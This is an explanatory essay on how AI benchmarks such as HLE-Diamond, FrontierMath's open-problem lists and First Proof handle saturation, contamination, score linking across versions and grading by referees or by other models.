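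HLE's own organisers made HLE-Diamond, splitting it evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points overall. Both score 78% on the reasoning questions, so the lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions, where they score 58% and 50% respectively. The organisers' choice of split therefore affects the lead, which would have been two points if three quarters of the questions had tested reasoning. The remaining difficulty now comes mostly from rare knowledge, and because the questions are public, a model could pick up some of that knowledge from the published answers.

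AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and how often models make up answers. Artificial Analysis reports that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new version, but the median change was 0.6 points. A few models must have dropped much further than the rest, so subtracting 2 points from an old score would be wrong for most models. Artificial Analysis also released a small set of public questions and adjusted it so that models score about the same on it as on the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that will suggest contamination.

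Reselecting questions is quick, but it doesn't produce any that are harder than the hardest old ones, so models start with high scores on the new versions. Going from 68% to 95% takes just over three doublings of the odds of success. That would take about 16 months if the odds doubled as fast as they did on the original HLE, and less than five months if they doubled as fast as on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

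### Comparing scores between versions

Scores on a new version also can't be compared directly with older ones. On the previous Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. On the new one, the gap is 12 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counts as open-weight although its developer hasn't released it for download yet. The best models that people can already download are 26 points behind. Replacing the tests can widen the gap even if no model has changed, though Artificial Analysis describes the result as open models falling "further behind". The new index gives weight to HLE-Diamond and a scientific programming benchmark, and open models do especially badly on both.

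The most direct way to restore the comparison is to run the same models on both versions. This gets expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, for example, costs about $10 per task on the new index. Developers also withdraw old models, and those that remain may score so close to zero on a harder version that their scores are little help in measuring its difficulty. Models that score in the middle of the range on both versions are the most useful.

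Researchers can sometimes score a model on a new version or subset of a benchmark without running the model again. If they have its results for all 70 CritPt v2 questions, they can calculate its score on the hard subset by counting only those 40 questions. If a new version changes the answer key but not the question, they can regrade the saved answers. Neither method can link the original CritPt to v2, because v2 has revised questions.

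When the old models are gone, researchers can use questions that appear in both versions. Suppose that the versions share 200 questions and two models get these results:

| | Score on its own version | Score on the shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, old version | 70% | 60% |
| Newer model, new version | 55% | 80% |

The newer model has the lower overall score, but its odds of success on the shared questions are 4 to 1, about 2.7 times the older model's odds of 1.5 to 1. If all the questions have the same slope in the item response formula, the newer model's odds on the old version would also be about 2.7 times the older model's. The older model's odds on that version were 2.33 to 1, so the newer model would have had odds of about 6.2 to 1, or a score of roughly 86%.

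With 200 shared questions, the 20-point difference between the models has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With only 20, the standard error would be 14 points, so the newer model might not be better at all.

Scores on shared questions can also mislead. These questions have been in use longest, so a newer model is more likely to have seen them in training. If the makers kept them because the older model failed them, the older model's score on them will understate its ability, just as HLE's release scores understated the ability of the models used to screen its questions.

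### Updating the questions continuously

HLE-Rolling, a proposed version of HLE, would be updated continuously instead of in occasional large revisions. This would let the organisers fix errors as they find them and replace questions that have leaked or become easy, but a score would mean little without a date.

If the organisers of such a benchmark replaced 5% of the questions each month, 54% of the original questions would remain after a year and 29% after two. Each month's version would share nearly all its questions with the one before, so linking neighbouring versions would be easy. But small errors in the links would add up. If each link made new models look half a point better than they are, the error would reach six points in a year. Running every new model on a fixed, private core of questions would reveal this drift.

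The organisers would also need a steady supply of good questions. For a benchmark with 2,500 questions, replacing 5% each month means finding 125 new ones. HLE's public set took about 28 attempts per question, and at that rate contributors would need to make 3,500 attempts a month. They would probably need more now, since today's models are much harder to stump.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Somebody has to know the answer to every question on an ordinary benchmark, which limits how hard the questions can be. A benchmark of unsolved problems doesn't have this limit, and models can't have memorised the solutions, because none exist.

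Testing models on a fixed list of unsolved problems also shows more accurately how often they succeed. AI companies had already announced several solutions to open problems, but as Adamczewski and Bloom note, following Terence Tao, companies announce their successes and not their failures. They also rarely report the cost or how much mathematicians helped. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a curated list a "denominator" for such results.

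Epoch AI released its first list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in early 2026 with 14 problems contributed by mathematicians. A computer program called a verifier can check a proposed answer to each problem. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have the set of symmetries known as M₂₃. Checking a candidate polynomial is quick, but nobody knew how to find one that met this condition.

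This format excludes most of mathematics, because a verifier can check an example but not a general proof. Dan Romik, one of the editors, points out in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format, but a proof would not.

Epoch AI first tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could usually solve easier variants with known answers, but on the real problems they either tried to reach a solution by optimisation or identified the problem as open and stopped.

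GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the problems, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and tried several times to prove. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the solution from the model. Epoch AI then found that three other models could solve it at least some of the time, so models from several companies were capable of solving it.

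Epoch AI's change log shows how much work such a list takes to maintain. By the end of July 2026, the list had grown to 50 problems, but Epoch AI had removed several others. These included Brian's conjecture, which it decided in hindsight was not notable enough, and two problems whose verifiers couldn't reliably detect a correct solution. One of those two, about knots, had been an example of the highest category, "Breakthrough".

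A list of who solved which problem depends on judgments about credit as well as on the verifiers. In August, a team found a polynomial for M₂₃ with help from AI. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, because one author said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions), although three people had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" and applied it to several problems.

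Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody has solved it, because a later model could look up the published solution. It therefore doesn't give models percentage scores. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, since Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. If so, a perfect solver would solve between 30 and 45 of the 50. Daniel Litt, another editor, concludes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

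### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős avoids some of these limits by asking for proofs. Each of its 68 conjectures has a formal statement in Lean, and a model succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a usable problem. (A few might be impossible to settle either way from Lean's axioms.)

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures from 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Volunteers had already translated 50 of the conjectures into Lean for a library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked the results. A program called Comparator checks that a submission proves exactly the original statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms and doesn't interfere with the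 checking.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom had initially counted a third solution by GPT-6 Astra, but they removed it after finding that it had cost $405. They had calculated its cost using an older model's prices, which were about half as high, because OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's.

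By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs and papers that month. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's score on the benchmark, because they didn't follow its rules.

OpenAI's release also shows why the choice of problems matters. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. It had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The model can't have become that much worse, so either the two sets of problems must have differed greatly in difficulty or OpenAI must have run the two tests very differently.

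When a problem in FrontierMath Erdős is solved, Epoch AI will exclude it only from comparisons of models whose training data might include the solution. No model it had tested by the end of October was recent enough for this to apply.

This prevents models from getting credit for memorised proofs, but it's unfair to the models that solved the problems. Removing all 17 solved problems reduces GPT-6 Astra's original score to zero on the remaining 51, because both of its solutions are among the 17. An equally good new model that solves just one of the 51 will look better. The effect is the same as when benchmark makers remove questions that a screening model can answer. Rerunning GPT-6 Astra on the 51 problems would help only if it solved some it had failed before.

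### First Proof

First Proof takes its problems from mathematicians' current research. The contributors have already solved them but haven't published the solutions, so every problem is known to be solvable and no model can have read the solution. Models answer with proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which other mathematicians have to read to check them.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first ten *First Proof* problems in February and released their own solutions about a week later. They didn't call the set a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no grading scheme. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check. It was also sometimes unclear how much a mathematician had guided the AI.

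For the second batch, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had contributors first try their problems on several leading models, without letting the companies that made them keep the data. The organisers dropped two problems whose solutions followed quickly from published results. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems.

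Thirty specialists then refereed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
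| OpenAI's model on its own | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil, the best system | Not tested | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | No official score | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* explains that the June scores are ranges because some solutions fell on the border between minor and major revisions. With only ten problems, classifying one of these solutions differently changes a score by ten points.

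The referees' reports show what a score leaves out. Systems often detailed the routine parts of a proof but skipped over the hardest step, or cited a paper for a result it didn't contain. On one problem, several solutions followed the contributor's earlier paper almost line by line without citing it. On another, a system impressed the referees with a correct proof that differed from the human one.

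In October, the organisers introduced a scale from −1 to 1 so that systems would stop submitting bad proofs. If a proof is either perfect or worthless, a system should submit it only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean, from an academic team, got four right, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none.

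First Proof concludes that frontier systems improved, because ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. They probably did, but a gain of two problems out of ten could also come from an easier set. Running June's version of ChatGPT on the October problems would show how much the models had improved, if referees were willing to read its proofs too.

Later systems are hard to add to the comparison because grading requires referees. *Continual Graph Memory* reports a test of its own system on the October problems, run after First Proof had graded the other systems. A language model marked the results by comparing the final statements with the published answers. It didn't check the proofs, so its marks aren't comparable with the referees'.

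### Judging difficulty without a solution

Epoch AI could not time people solving the problems in Open Problems because they were unsolved. It instead asked the contributors how many mathematicians had seriously tried each one, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asked how long the most suitable mathematician would have to work full time for a 50% chance of solving it. Those estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, although many contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

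The number of attempts matters because a problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it. Suppose half of all unsolved problems are accessible, with a 30% chance of success per serious attempt, and the other half are hard, with a 1% chance. The probability that a problem is accessible is still 26% after three failed attempts, but falls to 3% after ten. A problem that three people have failed to solve may well be easy for somebody who knows the right technique, but after fifty failures it almost certainly isn't.

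Bloom used to criticise the use of his website as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website listed them, and their solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. AI has also solved a few famous problems that had been the subject of many papers.

Even a well-studied problem can turn out to be easier than it looked. One of Bloom's 68 problems concerns colouring networks so that connected points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours however close all its finite pieces came to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra showed, with an elementary argument, that three colours are enough if the pieces are close enough. The model solved the problem in all six attempts, one of which cost $47, but failed every attempt at most of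 the other problems.

Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, similarly says that the problems no system solved in June aren't necessarily harder, and may just be further from published work (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese report on the results). This would also explain why people's estimates are a poor guide to what models can solve, since models are trained on far more of the literature than any person has read.

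Choosing notable problems creates a bias of its own. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures randomly sampled from mathematicians' papers. A random sample gives a better estimate of how often AI can settle a typical conjecture, but many typical conjectures have had little attention. A curated list is better for testing whether AI can solve the conjectures mathematicians care about most.

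### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

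The benchmarks' makers had already accepted part of this argument. Adamczewski and Bloom had written ten days earlier that the effect of AI's solutions would depend on experts understanding the ideas in them, and that this work of understanding had "only begun". Abouzaid and colleagues had said in February that First Proof covers only the last stage of research, after someone has found the right question and developed the concepts needed to answer it.

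Romik makes the best case for using open problems anyway, which is that solving one contributes to mathematics, while solving an exam question only produces a test result. For example, after GPT-5.4 Pro proved Brian's conjecture, he planned to write up the proof and perhaps follow up on the model's ideas. But Brian had posed the conjecture himself and wanted to see it solved. When a company publishes hundreds of proofs in one day, there may be nobody ready to do that work for each of them.

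The objection applies less to First Proof, because its problems aren't famous and its contributors have already understood and solved them. The medallists' argument is also about how the race affects mathematics. It doesn't imply that the scores are wrong, since a model can solve a famous problem even if nobody learns much from the proof.

### When people can no longer write or mark the questions

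Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that all benchmarks are approaching a more basic limit. As models improve, people will no longer be able to write questions that separate the best models, to check the reference answers, or to judge a long solution as a whole. They will also be unable to tell a hard question from a badly posed one.

Some evidence supports each part of this. FrontierMath's writers and reviewers missed errors in 42% of its problems, and mathematicians struggled to check some of the first solutions to First Proof. In October, each of the ten new First Proof problems was solved by at least one system. But people haven't reached the limit yet, since thirty referees graded all the solutions that month, and the five systems' scores ranged from zero to nine.

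Marro and colleagues propose letting models write the questions and find the mistakes, so that people only have to settle specific disputes. It is often much easier to check one alleged error than to confirm that a 50-page proof is right. Their method works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models look for errors in both. If a criticism of either holds up, the question is dropped.
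3. Another model answers the question.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or points to a specific error or gap in it.
5. The two models debate the criticism, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person decides.

An answer counts as correct if no criticism of it succeeds. The chance of this is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

where β is the answering model's strength, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than that model's usual ones. This is the curve from item response theory with a slope of 1, and α + δ is the question's difficulty.

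Marro and colleagues tested the method with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions, and the models gave 2,464 answers. People with master's degrees or PhDs spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The ranking agreed well with the models' results on three mathematics contests, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. The ranking hardly changed when weak models, including GPT-3.5, settled the disputes instead of people.

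This shows that the method works when the models differ greatly, but almost any mathematics test would put GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models clustered at the top, and a replacement for saturated benchmarks has to separate models like these. The result with weak judges is encouraging, but people could also settle the disputes in this test, so it doesn't show that they could settle disputes between models far more capable than they are.

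The method can also accept a wrong answer if every critic overlooks the same mistake. Marro and colleagues checked for this by comparing pairs of accepted answers to the same question. About 4% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. Among the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. That could mean these models were nearly always right, or that they sometimes made the same mistakes. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that better critics may find mistakes in answers that today's critics accept.

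The method is also limited because a model must be able to answer its own question. The best model therefore gets only questions that weaker models have already answered correctly. If it can solve all of them, the method can show that it is the best but not how far ahead it is.

Unsolved problems in Lean don't have that limit, because nobody has to know the answer or even follow the proof. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how Lean certified the result before there was a complete proof that people could read. People still have to write the formal statement and check that it means what mathematicians intended. Such a statement can be written for much of mathematics, but not for a legal opinion or a building plan.
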